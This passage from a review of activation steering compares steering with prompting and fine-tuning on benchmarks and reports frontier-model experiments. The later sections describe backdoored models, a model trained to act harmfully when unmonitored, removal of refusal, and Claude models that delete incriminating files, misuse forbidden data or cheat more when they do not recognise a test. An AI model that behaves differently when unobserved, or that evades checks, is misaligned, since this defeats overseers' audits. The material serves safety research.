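Vectors from descriptions and profiles, including a persona vector for boldness, changed what the models reported about themselves but never changed their play beyond the threshold in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the models' own choices changed their play but not their self-reports. Raising the strength did not remove the gap between self-reports and play. Vectors from game instructions appeared to change both, but most of their effect on play came from surface cues such as wording about large quantities. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, these vectors kept 32 per cent of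 their effect on play, while vectors from the models' own choices kept 74 per cent.

The vectors that changed play also did not seem to capture a general preference for risk, since a vector from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other. Transfer was far worse than Nguyen and colleagues found for acknowledging cues. Acknowledging a cue takes much the same form in any answer, whereas turning over another card and pumping a balloon have little in common beyond the risk, so the vector from the card game may mostly represent features of that game.

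The directions that changed how models played and those that changed their questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them. Adding one of each moved reported and actual risk-taking the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite ways in 77.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent before. A model could then describe itself as cautious while playing recklessly. Prompts produced a similar ranking of the four sources, so the gap between self-report and behaviour is not peculiar to steering vectors. The study measured the probabilities of short answers, not behaviour in long agent tasks. An operator who steers a purchasing agent towards caution should measure its spending and put little weight on its description of itself.

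Behaviour that appears only under unknown conditions is even harder to test. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour trained into a model that a secret trigger in the prompt sets off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. They built one steering direction from six questions in Anthropic's method for detecting such models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model does not know the trigger.

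Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks, which many tests of side effects use, can miss the damage steering does to written answers. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering often degrades performance considerably, and recommends measuring this with small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity on high-quality text. The shop should also read some of the steered letters to catch damage the benchmarks may miss.

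### Why the same direction can have different effects

A little calculus shows how transfer can fail. For a small push, the logit difference after steering is approximately

$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, \nabla m(h) \cdot v$$

where the gradient $\nabla m(h)$ describes how the later layers respond to small changes at the activation $h$. The steerability of one question is then about $\nabla m(h) \cdot v$. If the later layers responded linearly, the gradient would be the same at every activation, and all questions with the same answer labels would have the same slope. In practice the slopes vary, so the gradient must vary too. A new prompt that moves the activations may also change what the vector does to them.

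Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, so steering that works on inputs like the training examples supports the linear representation hypothesis only locally. Steering transfers well only if the direction has the same effect over a much larger region.

Hewitt tested two assumptions that often accompany the hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic stated them in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector along a concept's direction represents more of that concept. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors. The shop relies on the first when it raises the strength to get more formality, and on the second when it adds a brevity vector.

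Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ to steer a model towards four tasks, one of which was to write with negative sentiment. Contrary to the first assumption, increasing the strength of $v$ changed which task the model performed rather than how strongly it performed the same task.

A few neurons are enough to produce such behaviour. Let $x$ be an activation's position along $v$, and consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$$

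This is zero up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$, then falls to zero at $x = 3$ and stays there. If these three neurons promote gloomy words and another three, centred on $x = 5$, promote a different task, then steering at strength 2 produces gloomy words and steering at strength 5 produces the other task. A prompt can also disable the vector. If a new system prompt moves the starting position from 0 to 1, strength 2 takes the activation to 3, where the first three neurons add nothing.

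His two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task break the second assumption, and they also have a simple toy version. If $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$, let three neurons compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

With $v_1$ alone, the three outputs are 1, 0 and 0. With $v_2$ alone, they are 0, 1 and 0. With both vectors, they are 0, 0 and 1, so combining the vectors removes the two original behaviours and produces a third.

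The obvious objection is that gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for an odd direction that the model never uses when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt does not accept that averages or dictionary features are more natural. He invites defenders of the hypothesis to propose a definition of naturalness that excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that one may exist.

He also allows that some directions may be truly linear. The evidence from vectors that nobody optimised to be strange is mixed. Subbiah and colleagues found that style vectors interfere with each other, but this usually weakened the style or broke the text rather than producing a third style. Kocielnik and colleagues added two directions and got both effects in most cases. Addition may work better when the two directions affect separate outputs, as seems to be the case for reported and actual risk-taking, than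 when both affect the same sentence.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested more directly whether an ordinary steering vector contains the direction for its concept. If it does, decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. The vectors evidently do not consist of the features labelled with their concepts. The model may have no single direction for each concept, but the autoencoder's features may also be at fault. Arad and colleagues had already found that the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it in the model's output.

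Hewitt advises expecting models to respond to interventions in complicated ways, and relying on thorough evaluation instead of assuming linearity. For the shop, this means testing the exact combination of system prompt, vectors and strengths it plans to use, and repeating the test when any of them changes. It should also count how many replies became less formal, because the average can rise while a large minority get worse.

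## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The online shop can test its formality vector thoroughly without learning whether a better system prompt would have been enough. To find out, it needs to compare prompts, fine-tuned models and steering vectors on the same requests, using the same judge. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 make parts of this comparison, but two of them leave out prompting and fine-tuning.

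### One score for many methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced *AxBench*, the benchmark that the RePS and HyperSteer experiments later used. They tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, at two layers in each. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write an instruction to bring up the concept, and they put that instruction before each request.

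GPT-4o-mini graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.67. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* gives examples of both cases. A model steered with an alcohol feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. Its response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. A model steered with a China feature answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response expressed the concept fully but scored zero overall because it ignored the question.

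The table gives the average overall scores in Wu and colleagues' tests. The figure for each model is the mean over its two layers.

| Method | Both models | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

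Prompting performed as well as LoReFT on the smaller model and much better than LoReFT on the larger one, probably because the larger model follows instructions better. LoRA performed no better on the larger model than on the smaller one.

Whether fine-tuning beats steering in this table depends on whether LoReFT counts as fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues classify it that way, although it edits activations. Without it, the evidence for fine-tuning is LoRA's modest lead over ReFT-r1 and a score of 0.676 for full fine-tuning. They had the resources to test full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

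The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, and the detection ranking differs sharply from the steering ranking. A linear probe had an average AUC of 0.940, almost the same as the difference in means at 0.942, but its steering score was only 0.098. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they classified the training examples raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157.

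### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues conceded that the autoencoders did poorly partly because their feature labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* followed up with human labels, taken from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with terms such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, it measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. It then dropped features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

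When the researchers clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B, the scores for several forums came close to AxBench's figure of about 0.6 for LoRA on that model. These scores are roughly three to four times what autoencoders had scored in AxBench, and well above the score for the difference in means. The paper's subtitle, that sparse autoencoders "can" outperform simple baselines, is therefore correct for some baselines, although prompting still scored higher.

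The better labels do not explain the whole gain. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. AxBench had sampled its features from a long list, while the reply kept only the best matches. These steered better than random features even when the judge graded them against their old automatic labels, so the selection itself also helped. An operator who wants one particular trait cannot count on it being among the selected features.

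The reply also says that it differs from AxBench in choosing a separate strength for each feature, instead of one for all features. But Wu and colleagues say that they too chose the strength separately for every concept, so this probably contributed little.

With the new labels, features expressed their concepts nearly as well as prompts did, so the remaining gap was mostly in fluency and relevance. The reply itself describes feature steering as "controlled damage" and as less useful in production than in research. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

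### What a stronger effect costs

AxBench's score covers only two side effects, relevance and fluency. A model could keep both and still get worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models using 15 metrics. One metric is the expression of the concept, and eleven are side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
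- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the following of checkable instructions
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- harmful answers to jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to new languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its result depends on which examples it gets.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

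$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$ and $s_j$ is its range, with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.4 on a scale up to 2, knowledge falls from 70 to 64 per cent, and nothing else changes. The two losses are 0.25 and 0.06, so $D$ is 0.31 / 11, or about 0.03. So $D$ can be small even when one metric falls sharply, and a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another.

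They ran each adjustable method at up to 14 strengths and plotted $D$ against concept expression. Stronger expression generally came with more side effects. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without a higher $D$. The most effective competitor was Heyman and Vandeputte's gated steering, applied at every layer. At its best setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

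This result hardly depends on giving the eleven side effects equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat the prompt on both expression and side effects. No method did so in 99.8 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 per cent for the larger. These figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent when the weights were concentrated on a few metrics. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

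No method beats the prompt on both measures at once, but another method can still be better for some purposes. The next table shows changes from the unsteered 9B model on English requests, with all scores on scales up to 2. The overall gain is the change in AxBench's harmonic mean.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
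| One fixed sentence as prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Gated steering, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Gated steering has the highest overall gain here, so it beats prompting on AxBench's measure. It loses its lead only when other side effects are counted too. It also needs more data than prompting, which needs no examples. In a separate run with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, gated steering's overall gain on the 9B model was 0.91, compared with 1.06 for prompting.

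Yang and colleagues think steering remains useful mainly because its strength can be adjusted, allowing stronger effects than their prompt produced. The second row weakens this argument, because the model expressed the concept more strongly when the fixed sentence told it to include the concept even if the answer made no sense than it did under any activation method. Rewording a prompt gives less precise control than changing $\alpha$, but it can move a model along the same trade-off.

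Methods that learn from the model's output did better than those that compute a direction from averages or take it from a dictionary. Two recent methods without such training, Spherical Steering and AUSteer, gained no more on the 9B model than a control vector built from randomly shuffled labels. The settings may not have suited them, but evaluations of new methods clearly need to include this control.

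At low strength, some steering vectors raised the 2B model's accuracy on an unrelated knowledge test. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain came from their particular directions, not from small disturbances in general.

### The same method in other languages

The shop would build its vector from English replies and use it for customers who write in other languages. SteerScope comes close to testing this. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method in English, then gave the models matching requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average overall gain in these four languages divided by the gain in English.

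| Method | English gain, 2B | Gain elsewhere, 2B | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gated steering, all layers | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS vector | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

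On the smaller model, the prompt kept its whole effect, while the difference in means lost more than half of its already small effect. On the larger model, the difference in means kept 88 per cent, so the method does not always lose that much. Because retention is a ratio, a weak method can still score well on it. A linear probe reached 1.23 on the 9B model because its gain rose from 0.21 in English to 0.26 in other languages, still far below the prompt's 0.98.

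Answers in other languages usually still expressed the concept, but they lost more relevance and fluency than answers in English. With the difference in means on the 2B model, concept expression rose by 0.31 both in English and in other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 elsewhere, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect on this model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more. If the shop checks only whether its Polish replies sound formal, it could miss that they no longer answer the question.

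### Steering one safety behaviour moves others

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. They used 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, made-up facts, morality and how a model treats its users. They steered three models of two to eight billion parameters to stop refusing harmful requests, make up fewer facts or show less bias, using five common ways of computing and applying a direction. They then measured the effects on all the other areas.

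If a score on the steered behaviour starts at $y$ and ends at $y'$, they define effectiveness as $(y' - y)/(1 - y)$, the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. For the $n$ datasets in other areas, they measure what they call entanglement:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

If one of four scores rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and two stay the same, entanglement is about 0.07. Improvements count as much as losses because both are unintended changes.

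Removing refusal worked best: the two strongest methods were over 50 per cent effective on the two larger models. Attempts to reduce bias were less than 20 per cent effective. The unintended changes were mainly in behaviour towards users, such as flattery, favouring certain brands or prolonging conversations, where scores dropped by as much as 76 per cent. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 per cent. Steering against made-up facts also shifted political answers, by 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another.

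Reasoning, however, barely changed, so an operator who checks a steered model only on exam questions could conclude that steering had changed nothing else. This stability was partly due to the researchers' standard procedure, which discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

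A gate, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target, often worked better than the filter. Siu and colleagues found that gating removed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. The gate worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary requests, so it applied the vector too often.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues do not compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning, so their results cannot show that steering disturbs other behaviours more than those methods do. They cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning made models less safe and preference training made them more sycophantic. In Anthropic's preliminary comparison, prompting shifted opinions on unrelated topics about as much as feature steering did.

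### One strength for all conditions

Operators normally choose a steering strength once and keep it fixed, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates methods the same way. It fixes each method's strength using separate data. The method must then pass three tests: it must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, cause little loss on general benchmarks, and keep working under changed conditions. Those conditions include an added role description, a different question template, a change of language, and text encoded in Base64, which rewrites it as letters, digits and symbols.

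On ordinary questions, changing the prompt could greatly alter the effect of steering. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, inference-time intervention raised the average probability of the answer without made-up facts from 0.59 to 0.83, but adding a role description lowered it to 0.68, and Base64 encoding lowered it to 0.48. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, however, a role description strengthened contrastive activation addition for refusal, from 0.75 to 0.86.

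Ding and colleagues report complete results for refusal, using contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the test of control. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability on all four models, while inference-time intervention did not preserve it on any. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B passed the test of changed conditions.

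These verdicts need careful interpretation because the control test combines several thresholds that the researchers set, and even a rise from 0.65 to 0.77 in Llama-2-7B-Chat did not pass. The Base64 results may also reflect the models more than the steering. A small model may be unable to read the encoded question and would then choose at random between two answers, which fits the many scores near 0.5.

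The measure of robustness is also flawed, because it divides the probability under changed conditions by the probability under ordinary ones without first subtracting the unsteered model's probability from each. In Gemma-7B, the combination that passed had raised the probability of refusal from 0.42 to 0.58, and Base64 lowered it to 0.48. The ratio of 0.83 was enough to pass, although only 0.06 of the 0.16 increase remained. SteerScope's retention measure avoids this problem by comparing each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language.

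*FaithSteer-BENCH* also lacks a prompting baseline, so its results do not show whether a system prompt would have held up better. They do suggest that the shop should test a vector at the exact strength it will use, on the range of inputs it expects.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

None of the four benchmarks ranks a prompt combined with a vector, although an operator can easily use both. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Braun and two co-authors steered properties of news summaries, such as topic and sentiment. Vectors gave stronger control than prompts but harmed the text at high strengths, while prompts preserved its quality. Combining the two gave the strongest control and, at moderate steering strengths, the best balance between control and quality.

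This makes sense if the harm grows with steering strength, because the vector needs to add only a little when the prompt already produces most of the change. Heyman and Vandeputte's gates also improved on a prompt alone for formatting instructions.

The steering strength has to stay moderate, however. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests, adding Auto Steer to a prompt at the tool's default strength made both Llama models less accurate. The shop could start with its best system prompt, add the formality vector at a low strength, and raise it only while the replies stay relevant and correct.

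### How far to trust these comparisons

All four benchmarks use small, old models. The largest is Llama-2-13B-Chat, and SteerScope, published in October 2026, uses Gemma 2 from 2024. Prompting's lead in AxBench grew with model size, and prompts also beat every trained edit on the 27B model in the later RePS experiments. If this trend continues, prompting should do even better on current models, but these benchmarks do not test that.

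The concepts tested in AxBench and SteerScope are a poor match for what most operators want. Both use the same list, made up largely of narrow topics, and the prompts instructed the model to mention these topics even where they did not fit. An answer about tax will usually become less relevant if it has to mention apple trees, but it can be made formal without losing relevance. The relevance losses in these tables may therefore overstate the loss from changing a style.

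Much of the ranking also depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Wu and colleagues had five people rate 30 outputs each. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with theirs, and the people's ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other, so the judge is about as reliable as one human rater, which is not very reliable for a single answer. *Steering LLMs?* lists some clear mistakes by the judge. In one, a feature for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge found no trace of the concept. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for any preference the judge has for one method's style of text.

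Another problem with AxBench is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training replies and graded the results. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the replies instead, and several scores stayed close to AxBench's. On the 9B model at layer 20, prompting scored 1.075 in AxBench and gained 1.03 in SteerScope's English test. The corresponding figures for difference-in-means steering were 0.322 and 0.35.

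Tuning the steering strength gives steering an advantage in both benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept and picked the one that worked best on requests from the same collection as the test requests. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on the full English test set, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. By contrast, a language model wrote one prompt for each concept, and nobody revised it. Prompting still won, which makes its lead more convincing.

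Training settings can matter even more than steering strength. A fixed vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, trained on example answers, scored 0.024 in AxBench and gained 0.057 in SteerScope. The same kind of vector scored 0.788 in the RePS experiments after a wider search for good settings. A low score in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a method.

Finally, the requests in AxBench and SteerScope's main comparison come from cooperative users, who don't try to make the model abandon its instructions. Prompts are most vulnerable to such attempts. In the RePS experiments, the vector held up far better than the prompt when users told the 27B model to ignore its system prompt.

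## Evidence from frontier models

Most evidence about steering the largest commercial models comes from two developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because few outsiders can edit these models' activations. The developers' tests mostly concern truthfulness and safety, so they provide little evidence on whether the online shop could make such a model more formal.

### From small to large open models

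Open models give a first indication of how steering changes with model size. In *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering*, Bao (2026) steered models towards and away from refusing requests. The table gives scores out of 100 for two sizes of Llama 3.1. CDAS is Bao's own method.

| Method | Causing refusal, 8B | Causing refusal, 70B | Suppressing refusal, 8B | Suppressing refusal, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
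| Difference in means | 99 | 83 | 16 | 6 |
| RePS | 100 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| CDAS | 100 | 100 | 91 | 84 |

The difference in means became weaker in both directions on the larger model, while the trained methods lost much less. Results also varied by model family. CDAS, the best method for Llama, scored only 30 for suppressing refusal on the small model Phi-3.5-mini, while RePS scored 84. Two sizes of one family are too few to establish a trend, and refusal is only one behaviour.

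### Truthfulness in Gemini

In 2025 Kurzeja and a colleague at Google DeepMind reported on steering Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's main commercial models. The team hoped steering vectors would improve factual accuracy beyond what prompts and fine-tuning achieved, need fewer examples, and let engineers respond quickly to problems such as a new jailbreak. Contrastive activation addition had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested it did not work on Gemini 1.5. The team therefore trained its vectors with BiPO, the preference method that makes one answer more probable relative to another.

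The training data was 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the steering vector raised accuracy on held-out questions by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and their answers in the prompt raised it by only 4.2 points, from 74.6 to 78.8 per cent. A rank-1 LoRA adapter raised it by 17.8 points.

The team repeated the tests after Google released a second version of Gemini 1.5. The vector still raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but the prompt with 256 examples now reached 95 per cent, and LoRA reached at least that. The vector had lost its advantage because the new models were much better at following instructions and learning from examples. Any steering method valued mainly for beating a prompt on an older model could lose its advantage in the same way.

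The vector avoids the compute needed to process a prompt with 256 worked examples in every request, but its other advantages also disappeared on the second version. On the first version, one training step on one question raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 10.5 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1 point. On the second, one example no longer produced a statistically significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. The vectors slightly improved freely written answers on the first version and slightly worsened them on the second.

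Some of the apparent early success came from a labelling error that swapped the right and wrong answers in HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers. Before the team found the error, the vector had seemed to raise accuracy from 25 to 56 per cent in one case. The team also concluded that the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and HaluEval were of low quality, so a vector might have learned simple patterns in the answers instead of truthfulness. The prompts could have taught the model the same patterns, so this problem weakens the case against steering as well as the case for it.

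The researchers who trained refusal vectors on single examples object that this kind of test misses the situations where steering matters most for safety. A developer who suspects that a model behaves well only under observation cannot fix this by telling it to behave. The researchers tested a model that others had trained to choose harmful actions when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Their best vector, trained on one prompt where the model behaved well, made it choose the harmful action on 93.4 per cent of the prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting the vector turned 83.4 per cent of its harmful choices into harmless ones.

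This is evidence that steering can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not reveal. However, the researchers had a model with a known fault, so they could check their answer, and its developers had made it switch between two clear modes. Nobody knows in advance whether a commercial model has such a hidden mode, so Anthropic has used steering to look for one.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

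Before releasing a model, Anthropic places it in invented situations where it could do something seriously wrong, such as deleting evidence. Capable models often recognise these situations as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model might act differently if it believed the situation was real. Insisting in the prompt that the situation is real could make the model more suspicious. Steering can weaken the recognition without adding anything to the prompt.

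Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment. On 100 prompts of this kind, the model said that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, and it never took the harmful action. The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness:

- Four sparse autoencoder features had become more active on such tests during training. Their labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Machine-generated text".
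- Six more features concerned related ideas, such as fantasy or living in a simulation.
- Four directions came from pairs of prompts. For one of them, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of the same sentence with "fictional".

They steered against one direction at a time, at every token, and excluded garbled answers. Steering against each direction made the model mention testing less often, and for some directions it also made the model misbehave, as the first row of the table shows. "Research sabotage" and "financial crimes" are two other sets of invented situations.

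| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most directions produced rates of 0 to 5 per cent on the original prompts. The research sabotage results come from 50 prompts, so the smaller increases represent only a few answers. The highest figure comes from the strongest of 14 directions, so it is larger than a typical effect.

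Any strong steering might make a model behave worse, so the researchers also steered against ten random autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no harmful actions. The random features are a good control for the ten chosen features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the four directions from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

The card's clearest example involves one of those four. While doing routine work at a company, the model found that a scan might expose its own earlier misconduct. Without steering, it refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered against the direction for being tested, it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may have recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it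 should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering, so the steering may have damaged its reasoning.

A direction may also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that steering against it weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to right and wrong, but could not rule it out. The results therefore show that some representations associated with testing contribute to the model's good behaviour, but do not measure how often it would misbehave in real use.

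An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 from the same training run was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes raised its rate of harmful actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that the improvement during training came partly from evaluation awareness and partly from better behaviour that did not depend on it.

The researchers also steered the model in longer conversations, in which another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. They had to steer less strongly to keep the text coherent. Several directions again made the model behave worse, and the largest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one case the model used private data marked "DO NOT USE" to train a classifier, while writing that this violated the company's policy. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model complying with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful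 goals of its own.

### Later models and a weaker effect

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training environments that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. The model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 by the end of training. The researchers then repeated the steering experiment at the middle layer with a fixed strength:

$$h' = h - 0.25\, n\, u$$

Here $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $n$ is the average length of an activation at that layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs rare.

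The effect was weaker, and random features accounted for more of it. In the long conversations, steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased bad behaviour, but steering with random features also did, to a smaller degree. Research sabotage did not increase. Blackmail attempts increased slightly with some directions but not with random ones. In tests of flattery and deceiving users, some directions made the model worse, others made it better, and random ones sometimes changed the scores by as much.

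The random-feature control matters more for Opus 4.5 than it did for Sonnet 4.5. If steering against a test direction raised bad behaviour by 3 points and random steering raised it by 2, only 1 point would be evidence about evaluation awareness, but an auditor without the control would attribute all 3 to it. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had noticeably less influence in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the directions and tests differed between the two models.

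Researchers can use the same method to look for hidden abilities. A model might deliberately answer dangerous biology questions badly, either because it recognises a test or because it is inclined to refuse. Steering Opus 4.5 against directions for test recognition and refusal did not significantly change its score on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign of deliberate underperformance on them.

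Recognition of tests became more common in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of the audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5.

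*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is reasonable, because a model that notices a test in 43 per cent of conversations might behave better, worse or about the same in them. An experiment that suppresses the awareness addresses that question more directly than a count of how often it occurs.

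A prompt can test the opposite change, by making a model more aware that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, cheated 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, so it may not represent the model's behaviour elsewhere. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the line, the difference would also understate how much its behaviour depends on believing it is being tested.

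### Models that notice or correct an intervention

Suppression works as a test only if the model does not detect the intervention, and some models can detect interventions. In October 2025, Anthropic published evidence in Transformer Circuits Thread that language models can introspect on their internal states. The researchers added a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and steering strength.

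That rate is too low for a model to monitor itself reliably, but high enough to complicate an audit. A model that detects something odd in its own processing might take it as another sign that it is being tested, which is the opposite of what the auditor wants. However, the researchers asked Opus 4.1 directly about injected thoughts. Auditors do not ask, so the model may detect them less often in an audit, or detect them without mentioning it.

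Models can also correct a steered answer while writing it. In 2026 research on resistance to steering, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes returned to the question after a steering vector had pushed its answer off topic, even though the vector was still active. Smaller models did this less often. An operator who reads only the first lines of a steered answer could therefore misjudge the vector's effect.

In the work on single-example vectors, an experiment on the small model Gemma 2 2B shows that it can be hard to tell what a steering vector has suppressed. The researchers started the model's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. Without steering, Gemma typically continued with "Just kidding!" and gave the right answer. Steering vectors removed this phrase from all the answers, but the model still switched to correct information, without any warning.

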